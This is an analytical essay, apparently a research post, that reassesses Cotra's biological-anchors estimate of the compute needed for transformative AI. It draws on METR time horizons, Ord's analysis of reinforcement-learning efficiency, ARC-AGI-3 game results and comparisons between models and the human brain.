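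It would also need a target task with slow feedback. Hernandez and colleagues listed transfer to reinforcement learning among the future work they were most excited about. To be informative about the horizon, such an experiment would have to compare tasks that differ in how long the model must work before it gets feedback, and measure how quickly the multiplier from pretraining falls as that time grows.

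## What language models trained since 2024 show about long tasks and new skills

Since 2024, developers have pretrained models on text as before, then given them reinforcement learning on tasks that take a person minutes or hours. No published experiment measures how much long-task training a pretrained model needs, but the results of this commercial training provide rough evidence. They bear on both claims in Cotra's 2020 argument, that long tasks need long training and that a model will learn new skills quickly only after long-horizon meta-learning.

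### How developers now train frontier models

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or broken code that must be fixed to pass a set of tests. It writes out its reasoning, runs code if it needs to, and submits an answer. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Feedback comes once per attempt, after thousands or even millions of tokens, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every token.

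Until recently, most language models got about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, which is all the training that comes afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind "reasoning models", and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

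Epoch AI also uses this to explain why GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it. OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. It could have continued until the total matched GPT-4.5's, but that would have taken more experiments and more high-quality training tasks than it had, and it was under competitive pressure to release a model. Epoch AI's comparison counts only the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising. Still, GPT-5 is a reason to be careful about judging a model's capability by its total training FLOP.

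Reinforcement learning soon began to use a lot of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford points to a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which suggests that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. If xAI's chart measures chip time, the share of FLOP would be lower, because chips spend much of reinforcement learning waiting for data. One forum commenter estimated that chips use about 12% of their arithmetic capacity while generating text for reinforcement learning, compared with about 40% in pretraining.

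Even when compute is split equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, Cotra's effective horizon stays very short, because it is an average over all the training signals and almost all of them come from pretraining. If reinforcement learning doubles the compute but adds hardly any signals, the average horizon rises from one token to about two. Kokotajlo's 2023 example also split compute equally, between short data points and far fewer long tasks.

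### How long a task models can complete

METR tests finished models on 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. The model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

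Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 50% horizon was about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 11 hours 59 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR enlarged its set of tasks during this period, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but the rise is far too large to be explained by that change alone.

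A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 80% horizons are much shorter. For Opus 4.6 it was a little over an hour, which makes β about 0.6. Some of this gap comes from the shape of the curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the curve can only fit those failures by flattening, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered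 results were strictly better.

The table shows how much other reasonable choices change the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6. The last three rows are approximate, because METR gives them as percentage reductions for recent models.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Only the tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Other curves | As low as 8 hours |
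| Treating every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths | About 8 hours, but very uncertain |

The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the larger set, counts only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. The task lengths are uncertain, and the longest are probably overestimates, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the list. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated even before Mythos, and METR now warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. The Mythos figure therefore shows that the model's time horizon is too long for this test to measure accurately.

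### What success on long tasks implies about training

Cotra's formula can be used to check whether a model could have reached this level by training only on tasks of the same length. Ord estimates that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters. By Cotra's formula, a model that size would need about 7 trillion training signals. If each signal took 16 subjective hours, training would take about 3e30 FLOP, or 6,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If each signal took one token, training would take about 1e25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2e25 for GPT-4.

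Developers don't publish the training compute of their newest models, but even a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's would use far less than 3e30 FLOP. So models have learned to complete tasks of many hours from training that relied overwhelmingly on short feedback, as Kokotajlo expected. METR also excludes tasks that are just long lists of short ones, so it would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem.

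Training on long tasks may still be necessary. Developers have trained models on longer and longer tasks while the time horizons METR measures have risen, but nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks they used or how long those tasks were. METR's results are consistent both with pretraining supplying nearly all the ability, so that only a little practice was needed to bring it out, and with each increase in horizon requiring a lot of new training on tasks of about that length.

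The tasks are also much like those that developers can most easily train models on. They are self-contained, with clear goals and results that a program can score. METR compares the people it times to new employees or freelancers, who lack the background knowledge of someone already working on the project. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic score.

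A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, directly compares METR's horizons with training compute. In its data, models trained with ten times more compute had 50% horizons about five times longer, or about three times longer among OpenAI's GPT models alone. At those rates, going from 16 hours to two and a half months would take another three to four orders of magnitude of compute. If a model with a 16-hour horizon took as much compute to train as Grok 4, the longer horizon would need about 5e29 to 5e30 physical FLOP.

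That is much closer to Kokotajlo's figure than to Davidson's, but the extrapolation is weak. The post couldn't separate the effect of compute from that of the better algorithms that arrived with it, so its slopes hold only if algorithms keep improving at the same pace. The GPT fit has only four data points. One commenter noted that two models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were already above the line through the older GPT models, and another expected the slope to change as this kind of training grew. A model with a horizon of two and a half months on software tasks might also still be unable to do much of what Davidson's definition requires.

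### How little a model can learn from a long attempt

The main theoretical argument for a high requirement now comes from Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Ord calculates how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning can each give a model. Late in pretraining, the next token is already fairly predictable, so seeing it provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, an attempt graded only as a pass or fail provides at most 1 bit, however long it is.

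He estimates that the first reasoning models used at least 10,000 tokens per attempt, and guesses a million for harder tasks like METR's. At three to five tokens per subjective second, 10,000 tokens take half an hour to an hour, and a million take two to four days. Both are medium horizons in Cotra's terms, even though people took only about an hour and a half to do the million-token tasks.

The table compares what a model could learn from 10 trillion tokens, Ord's figure for GPT-4's training data, if a developer used all of them in one way. The last row applies his method to the twelve-day tasks in Kokotajlo's example.

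| Kind of training | Tokens per attempt | Number of attempts | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Feedback on every token | None | 30 trillion bits |
| Reinforcement learning, early reasoning models | 10,000 | 1 billion | 1 billion bits |
| Reinforcement learning, tasks like METR's | 1 million | 10 million | 10 million bits |
| Reinforcement learning, twelve-day tasks | 4 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million bits |

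A model can learn at most one three-millionth as much from million-token tasks as from pretraining on the same amount of text. Making a model reliable is harder still, because an attempt provides a full bit of information only if the model had an even chance of success. If it already succeeds 90% of the time, an attempt provides about 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% it provides 0.08. This may be one reason 80% horizons remain so much shorter than 50% horizons.

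Ord's calculation expresses Cotra's horizon problem in bits, which gives a sense of how much Kokotajlo is assuming. The 100 million long tasks in Kokotajlo's example would provide at most 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, about a sixtieth the size of the human genome. Everything the model has to learn specifically from long tasks would have to fit into that. A simple lesson such as Cotra's "keep going left" would fit easily, but it is much less clear that the judgement needed to run a research project would.

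Ord qualifies the argument by noting that his figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Developers can also provide more than one bit by giving partial credit. The bits differ in value too, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to doing the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is nearly worthless. The success of reinforcement learning since 2024 suggests that these qualifications matter a great deal. A few bits can be very effective if the model already has the necessary skills and only has to learn when to use them.

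Ord attributes that success to reinforcement learning teaching narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's early Atari system became superhuman at individual games, but training it on one game usually made it worse at learning another. Pretraining gives a model some knowledge of everything people write about, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised even their developers. Ord expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning takes over from pretraining. If he is right, developers would have to train models separately for each kind of long task, and a system that can do almost any job would take far more compute than one that can write software.

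### Whether reinforcement learning can keep scaling

In his other paper, Ord measures the returns to reinforcement learning using charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. When o1 used 100 times more compute to answer each question, its score on a difficult maths exam rose from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning only raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more compute. The chart for o3 shows roughly the same rate, with 10,000 times more compute raising the score from 26% to 88%.

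Ord then combines this with earlier estimates that 1,000 times more compute for thinking is worth 100 times more training compute, which is about the increase from one GPT generation to the next. By this calculation, getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Companies could afford the first millionfold increase because they started from almost nothing, and Ord estimates that it at most doubled the total cost of training. Another would multiply the total cost by about a million. Starting from Grok 4, a single generation's worth of progress would take more than 1e32 FLOP.

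*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) disputes this. It objects that it is hard to draw strong conclusions from slopes based on a few points on a company's charts, and that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. The second objection is weaker, because Ord found a later version of the chart with the relative scale marked.

The better objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. Epoch AI cites a study in which a method called Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, an older method. Doubling the slope halves the number of orders of magnitude needed, so Ord's factor of 10,000 would become 100 and his factor of a million would become 1,000. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so its result may not hold at their scale. But OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small part of the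 total cost, so it is probably more efficient now than the early charts suggest.

Epoch AI and Ord agree that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching a model to make good use of much longer chains of reasoning. It doesn't seem to fit many more steps of thought into the processing of a single token. Cotra gave a similar reason for thinking that horizons might be short, which was that a model could learn short steps and combine them into long decisions. Longer reasoning also means that some of the compute for long tasks has moved from training to use, so estimates of training compute don't include it.

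### Learning an unfamiliar game

METR measures how well models do familiar kinds of work. Cotra expected long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar things as efficiently as a person does, and another test has measured that ability much more directly.

In 2020 she wrote that there had been no strong demonstration of a model learning something that would take a person several minutes to learn, such as a new video game. She estimated that training a model to learn new games as fast as people do would take 2e25 FLOP, with a horizon of one subjective hour.

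In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how efficiently AI learns, published a test close to what she had in mind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of new games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action. They must find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning, then apply this over at least six increasingly difficult levels. The designers avoided words, numbers and similarities to existing games so that players couldn't rely on what they already knew.

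The score depends on how many actions the player takes, not on how long they think. For each level, the designers compare a model with the median person who completed it on first seeing the game. *Schema* (2026) explains that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a model that takes twice as many actions as that person gets about a quarter of the credit. Later levels also count for more. The score is a good measure of what Cotra meant by efficient learning, because it reflects how much experience the model needs.

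The best model at the March release scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's new model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With a second harness, which also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses its earlier conversation, Astra scored 99.9%.

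With that second harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after models learned to solve the games.

### How much of the improvement is better learning

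The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% probably exaggerates how much models improved at learning, because the early scores also reflected other weaknesses, including poor memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness.

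Difficulty with vision may also have lowered models' scores on ARC-AGI-3. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games whose rules the player must discover, includes five games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games without the grids. People played the original games more efficiently than models did, but they showed no such advantage on the text versions. The copies couldn't be exact, since some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, and five games is a small sample. But the experiment suggests that some models that did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 were already reasonably good at working out unfamiliar rules.

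Even so, a large improvement remains under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, compared with 62.7% for Astra.

Astra's training is a bigger uncertainty. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained earlier models on enormous numbers of puzzles like those in its previous two tests. It cites a Gemini model that correctly used the tests' numbering of colours without being told it. The foundation keeps most of the new games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones, but a company could still invent thousands of games and train a model to learn them.

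If OpenAI did that, Astra's success would be weaker evidence of unexpected transfer. It would still be evidence about the horizon, because Astra would have meta-learned with a horizon of minutes, the length of a game. Either way, the result counts against the idea that training has to reproduce evolution's feedback over months or years before a model can learn anything new efficiently.

### How far Cotra's estimate applies

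Astra's results neither confirm nor refute her figure of 2e25 FLOP, because she imagined a small model trained only to learn games, whereas Astra is a general language model that also writes code and does mathematics. As a prediction of the compute language models would need to learn games this well, her figure would have been much too low. GPT-4 took about that much compute in 2023, and three years later the best models still did very badly at ARC-AGI-3, despite better algorithms. A specialised model might have succeeded earlier.

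The games are also easier than the ones she had in mind, which take a person several hours to learn. The foundation designed its games for sessions of about 20 minutes, and people can solve most of them in a few minutes. With a horizon of 20 minutes, her formula gives about 8e24 FLOP instead of 2e25, which makes the long delay more surprising.

Astra needed little experience of each game but did a great deal of computation on it. Its run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000, or roughly $470 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, with a $5 bonus if they completed it. Experience matters more for Cotra's argument, because there is no time to collect a huge training set when a model has to keep up with new research or a changing job. The cost would still matter to a business deciding whether to use the model.

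### What each side can conclude

Kokotajlo's position looks considerably stronger than it did in 2020. Models whose training signals come almost entirely from predicting the next token can now do many hours of software work and learn a small, unfamiliar world from less experience than a typical person needs. They were trained with far less compute than a horizon of months would imply. The way Astra learned also fits Cotra's 2023 suggestion that developers could make up for weak in-context learning by having a model reason aloud and store what it learns in an external memory. Astra kept notes in its own compact code, recording the rules of a game, the positions of objects and the next steps in its plan.

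Someone who still finds Cotra's original argument convincing can answer that it was about skills that take a long time to learn, which neither test covers. METR's tasks last 30 hours at most, and the games last minutes. The games are deterministic and have a definite end. ARC Prize says that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world and that it is "not claiming" Astra is AGI. A new employee may spend months learning a job from colleagues who disagree and results that arrive late. Cotra's own video-game estimate assumes that the horizon for learning a skill is as long as the skill takes to learn. If that holds generally, a model of a given size needs 1,000 times as much training compute to learn a job that takes 1,000 hours as to learn a game that takes one hour.

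That answer is reasonable, but it means abandoning the naive default, which assigns months or years to every kind of fast learning. Practice at skills that are quick to learn may also transfer to skills that take much longer. How well it transfers may depend heavily on memory. Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the harness changed how it kept track of earlier events. Those games mostly take a person a few minutes, while a model learning a profession would have to keep track of months of events.

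## Whether the human brain is a guide to model size and training cost

Horizon length is only one input to Cotra's formula. The others depend on model size, which she estimated from the human brain. If a much smaller model could be transformative, training it would take far less compute, even if she was right about horizons.

### From the brain to 3e14 parameters

Cotra's figure for the brain draws on a report Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match the brain's abilities. Cotra's central value is 1e15 FLOP/s. Counting synapses, the connections between neurons, gives a similar number. The brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, and each passes a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. If each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs between 1e13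 and 2e15 operations per second.

Her model is ten times larger, at 1e16, because she judged that model designs in 2020 were somewhat worse than the brain's.

To estimate parameters from computation, Cotra looked at existing neural networks, which perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter per input. She guessed that a transformative model would have to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Synapses fire at roughly that rate, and people read about four words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so a model running at 1e16 operations per second would have 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. She expected developers to keep the parameter count low, because smaller models need less training data, and settled on 3e14.

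The brain therefore determines only the size of the model. The three horizon hypotheses are estimates of how much compute it would take to train a model as good as the brain using ordinary methods. As Epoch AI points out, they don't correspond to any biological process.

### What a smaller model does to the estimate

Under the formula, a model with a tenth of the parameters does a tenth of the computation per second and needs about a sixth as many training signals, so training it takes about 1/63 as much compute. The table applies the formula to three model sizes, keeping Cotra's ratio of computation to parameters.

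| Model | FLOP per subjective second | Parameters | Horizon of 32 seconds | Horizon of 8.8 hours | Horizon of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's central model | 1e16 | 3e14 | 2e32 | 2e35 | 2e38 |
| Same computation as the brain | 1e15 | 3e13 | 3e30 | 3e33 | 3e36 |
| One trillion parameters | 3e13 | 1e12 | 7e27 | 7e30 | 7e33 |

Cutting the parameter count from 3e14 to 1e12 reduces every estimate by a factor of about 29,000, which is four and a half of the six and a half orders of magnitude between Davidson's number and Kokotajlo's. If a trillion parameters are enough, 1e36 FLOP is very hard to defend, because it would require an average horizon of about 140 years.

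But model size alone is unlikely to explain Kokotajlo's figure. With a horizon of 8.8 hours, the formula gives 3e29 FLOP for a model with about 170 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3. Few people would expect a model that small to transform the economy with 2020 algorithms. With a horizon of 32 seconds, 3e29 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 8 trillion parameters, a much more plausible size for a transformative model.

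### Dialysis machines and solar panels

Cotra made the model larger than the brain partly because of how human inventions compare with their natural counterparts. Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, had made a rough list of such comparisons, in which the human version typically needed 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass for the same performance. For example, a dialysis machine uses an average of about 170 watts per patient, while a pair of kidneys might use half a watt. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy slightly more efficiently than leaves do, but take about 10,000 times as long to generate as much energy as went into making them.

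In 2026 David Schneider-Joseph, commenting on the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, objected that most of these comparisons have little to do with how good machine learning was in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Scott Alexander repeated the comment in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed this.

The objection seems right, and it exposes an inconsistency in the framework. Cotra assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, or 100- to 1,000-fold over twenty years. The compute requirement should therefore be far higher with algorithms from 2000 than with algorithms from 2020, but a comparison between kidneys and dialysis machines can't show the difference. One item on the list, the number of operations a chip performs per watt, did improve about a thousandfold between 2000 and the late 2010s. But that measures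 hardware, and the adjustment is supposed to show how well algorithms use each operation.

It is less clear how much this changes Cotra's estimate. Schneider-Joseph quotes an adjustment of about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one, but Cotra's training estimates use one order of magnitude for model size and about three for the lifetime hypothesis. The 2.5 figure is the middle of Christiano's typical range, so it probably describes the comparison with nature, which Cotra then reduced to a factor of ten for model size.

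Her estimates would be 63 times lower with no adjustment for size, and about 500 times higher with the full 2.5 orders of magnitude. Schneider-Joseph's criticism shows only that kidneys and leaves are poor evidence for either direction, not which direction is right.

Cotra did have one check that depended on the state of machine learning. Her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong. It is hard to say what would have counted as obviously wrong, because bees and models like GPT-3 do such different things. When she posted the report to LessWrong, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

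### Training for one human lifetime

The lifetime hypothesis avoids estimating model size by starting from how much one brain computes as a person grows up. Cotra allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for someone to reach their most productive age. At 1e15 FLOP/s, that comes to 1e24 FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar.

Cotra then raised this estimate by about three orders of magnitude, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that AI models already needed much more experience than a person gets, about 100 lifetimes of reading for GPT-3 and 10,000 lifetimes of play for AlphaStar. Babies may also be born with a rough grasp of faces, objects and language, which a model would have to learn or its developers would have to build in. Finally, on Christiano's list, human inventions compare even worse with nature in the cost of making them than in the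 cost of running them, and Cotra thought training was more like making something.

This took the median to 1e27, and her penalty for amounts of compute that companies could already afford raised it to 1e28. This is the closest of her medians to Kokotajlo's 3e29 on a logarithmic scale, but she gave the hypothesis only a 5% probability.

She could see two ways for it to be true. A large model might need far less data than current trends suggested, but she knew of no plausible way to achieve that quickly. Or a small model, with perhaps a trillion parameters or fewer, might become transformative after training on tasks lasting one to ten seconds. That would make human designs much more efficient than the brain, which seemed unlikely to her given how human inventions usually compare with nature.

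Her other objection, like the penalty, was economic. If so little compute were enough, investors would have been badly mispricing AI, and the world economy would have been about to jump from 3% annual growth to 30% without passing through the rates in between.

This argument is good against the lower part of the distribution but weak against the median. At the price Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, 1e28 FLOP would have cost about $100 billion, more than any company could have spent on a training run.

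Grok 4 provides a rough test of the small-model version. For a model with a trillion parameters that performs 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, her formula gives 7e24 to 7e25 FLOP at horizons of one to ten seconds. xAI has since used about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which has not transformed the economy. The lowest-compute form of the hypothesis therefore looks wrong, although a requirement of 1e28 FLOP or more could still be right.

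Some people think a human lifetime is the most natural comparison for training a model. *No human brains are not much more efficient than computers* described evolution as the brain's training, and a commenter replied that training a model is much more like what a brain learns after birth. The best comparison is probably somewhere between the two, because training usually starts from random parameters, while a baby's brain already has a structure that evolution spent a very long time finding. Developers have to find their own substitute for that structure.

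Kokotajlo's number is 300,000 times the computation one human brain does while growing up, so he wasn't assuming that a machine would learn as efficiently as a child.

### The genome and evolution

The genome hypothesis starts from the fact that evolution searched through genomes, which contain instructions for growing a brain and are small enough to fit on a CD, rather than through all possible brains. Cotra therefore imagined a model with only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the genome, that does as much computation as her central one. With horizons of one to 32 years, the median was 3e33 FLOP.

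Such a model would perform more than ten million operations per parameter every second, whereas Cotra expected about thirty for an ordinary network. She doubted that anyone could design such a model soon. It would be closer to a conventional computer program than to a neural network, and its designers would have to know a great deal about how it should think. She also saw little evidence that SGD could find good parameters for something so unusual. The 10% she gave the hypothesis came mostly from the other reading of it, as a guide to how much long-task data an ordinary network needs.

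For the evolution hypothesis, she multiplied how long animals have had neurons, about 1e16 seconds, by how much computation all their nervous systems perform each second. Tiny animals matter as much as large ones in this estimate. About 1e21 nematode worms are alive at any moment, and at 10,000 FLOP/s each they perform 1e25 FLOP/s in total, compared with about 7e24 FLOP/s for all living humans. Multiplying 1e25 FLOP/s by 1e16 seconds gives 1e41 FLOP.

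Cotra thought developers could do better than evolution, for example by using smaller populations or selecting directly for intelligence. She still left the median at 1e41, partly to allow for things she might have missed, such as the computation to simulate the DNA of very simple animals. Her total also leaves out the computation to simulate the animals' environment. One defender of the estimate calculated that using a modest graphics chip for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface would increase the total by less than half. If every worm needed its own chip, however, the total would rise by about seven orders of magnitude.

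Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on Cotra's figure during a 2023 mentorship programme. In *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors*, they considered estimating evolution's computation from thermodynamics instead of from brains. They also objected that some of her inputs range over many orders of magnitude, and that it is strange to convert FLOP into intelligence at all.

None of this matters much to someone who uses evolution only as an upper bound. Karnofsky defends the method on roughly those grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. But these bounds are too wide to help choose between 1e29 and 1e36 FLOP, since both figures are well above a lifetime's computation and well below evolution's.

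### Birds and aeroplanes

In his 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo disputes a common argument for expecting AI to take a long time: that the brain is far more complicated and efficient than any artificial network, and nobody understands how it works. Kokotajlo argues that evolution tends to produce things that are complicated, efficient and hard to understand, even when something simple and wasteful would also work. The brain would therefore look this way whether or not a simple network could do the same job.

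His example is birds, which steer by constantly adjusting the shape of their wings and feathers and use very little energy. Early aeroplanes had much cruder controls and burned a lot of fuel, but once engines were powerful enough for their weight, inventors got them to fly without first having to understand feathers.

Efficiency may also matter less for AI than it seems. The commenter who preferred the lifetime comparison notes that running a computer that uses 10,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less than the local minimum wage.

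This is a strong reply to the argument from complexity, but it doesn't show that brain size is irrelevant, because the aeroplane in the analogy still needs enough power. Kokotajlo took the AI equivalent of enough power to be a network about the size of the brain, trained for something like a human lifetime, and thought the history of flight weakly supported using this as a milestone. In 2021 he was still using the brain to judge scale, but by the 2023 dialogue he had lost confidence in comparisons with its size as well.

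In an exchange with another researcher about Cotra's report, Kokotajlo gave one reason to doubt that the human brain is a good guide to model size and training cost. A developer can choose between a bigger model and longer training, but a long childhood is dangerous for an animal because it may die before it reproduces. Brains may therefore have evolved to be large so that they could learn quickly. The other researcher replied that evolution always optimizes for several things at once (birds, for example, had to do more than fly), and that Cotra's comparisons with nature already reflect this. To show that brains are a special case, Kokotajlo would need to name something specific that evolution had favored at the expense of computation.

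A short childhood seems to be such a goal, and the numbers are consistent with this. A person has at least 1e14 synapses and about 1e9 seconds in which to train them, or 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. GPT-3 had fewer than two parameters for every subjective second of its training. By the standards of machine learning, the brain is very large for the amount of data it gets, and a developer with plenty of data has no obvious reason to copy that ratio.

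### The size of current models

Companies that make the leading models usually keep the models' sizes secret. Ord estimates that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters. Elon Musk said in late 2025 that Grok 4 had 3 trillion and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025 and made its parameters public. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them to process each token.

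Cotra's 3e14 is fifty times the largest of these figures. The gap in computation is wider. At four tokens per subjective second, Kimi K2 performs about 2.6e11 FLOP in that time, roughly 40,000 times less than her central model and a quarter of her estimate for a mouse, yet it can write working software. Algorithmic progress since 2020 explains part of this, but anyone starting from these models would be unlikely to guess that useful cognitive work requires a model larger than a human brain.

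Reasoning models narrow the gap by thinking at much greater length than a person does. If a model used a trillion parameters for every token and generated a million tokens on a task that takes a person 90 minutes, it would perform about 4e14 operations for every second the person works, nearly half of Cotra's estimate for the brain. A model's total computation on a task may therefore be closer to the brain's than their relative sizes suggest. But the extra computation comes from generating more tokens, so it doesn't require more parameters or the extra training data they would need.

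Someone who trusts the comparison with the brain can reply that these models make up for their smaller size by training on more data. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 5,000 lifetimes of reading by Cotra's conversion. That is fifty times as much data as GPT-3 got. Larger networks generally learn more from each example, so a system that had to learn from as little experience as a person might have to be much closer to the brain in size. In 2020 Cotra suggested that models learned new skills poorly because they were still too small. Astra's success with unfamiliar games counts against that suggestion only if Astra is much smaller than the brain.

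However, training on more data doesn't necessarily take a lot of compute. Kimi K2 took about 3e24 FLOP to train, only three times what Cotra estimates a brain performs in 32 years, because the model takes so much less compute to run than a brain. Where text is plentiful, a small model can be trained on thousands of lifetimes of data with relatively little compute. The reply is much stronger for work where nobody can supply that much data, such as research in a new field or projects that take months to produce a result.

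## Whether frontier training has already reached 1e29

Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is about 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4 in 2025. That is 600 times less than Kokotajlo's 3e29, but his figure assumes 2020 algorithms, and xAI had five more years of improvements. If algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 1.3 each year, which is roughly what Cotra assumed, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 2e27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If it grew by a factor of three each year, the equivalent is 1.2e29 FLOP, and with a factor of six it is 4e30.

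Frontier training had therefore reached 1e29 by 2025 if efficiency improved by a factor of at least 2.9 a year, and 3e29 if it improved by a factor of at least 3.6. The best-known estimate is about 3, so the answer depends on differences much smaller than the error in any existing measurement. To reach 1e36, efficiency would have had to improve by a factor of more than 70 every year.

Nobody has published a compute estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which would put a 2026 run at 2.5e27 physical FLOP. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that capabilities have recently improved over a year without much growth in training compute. Even if compute did not grow at all, a sixth year of threefold progress would bring a 5e26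 FLOP run to about 4e29 FLOP in 2020 terms, slightly above Kokotajlo's number.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown trained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012, and counted the FLOP each needed. Matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the compute required had halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

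Cotra assumed slower progress than that, with the requirement halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on improving an image recognition score, but not on improving a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said she had spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other.

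She also limited how far algorithms could improve. For short horizons, she allowed about two orders of magnitude of improvement between 2020 and 2100. If algorithms improved threefold each year, developers would have used that up in a little over four years.

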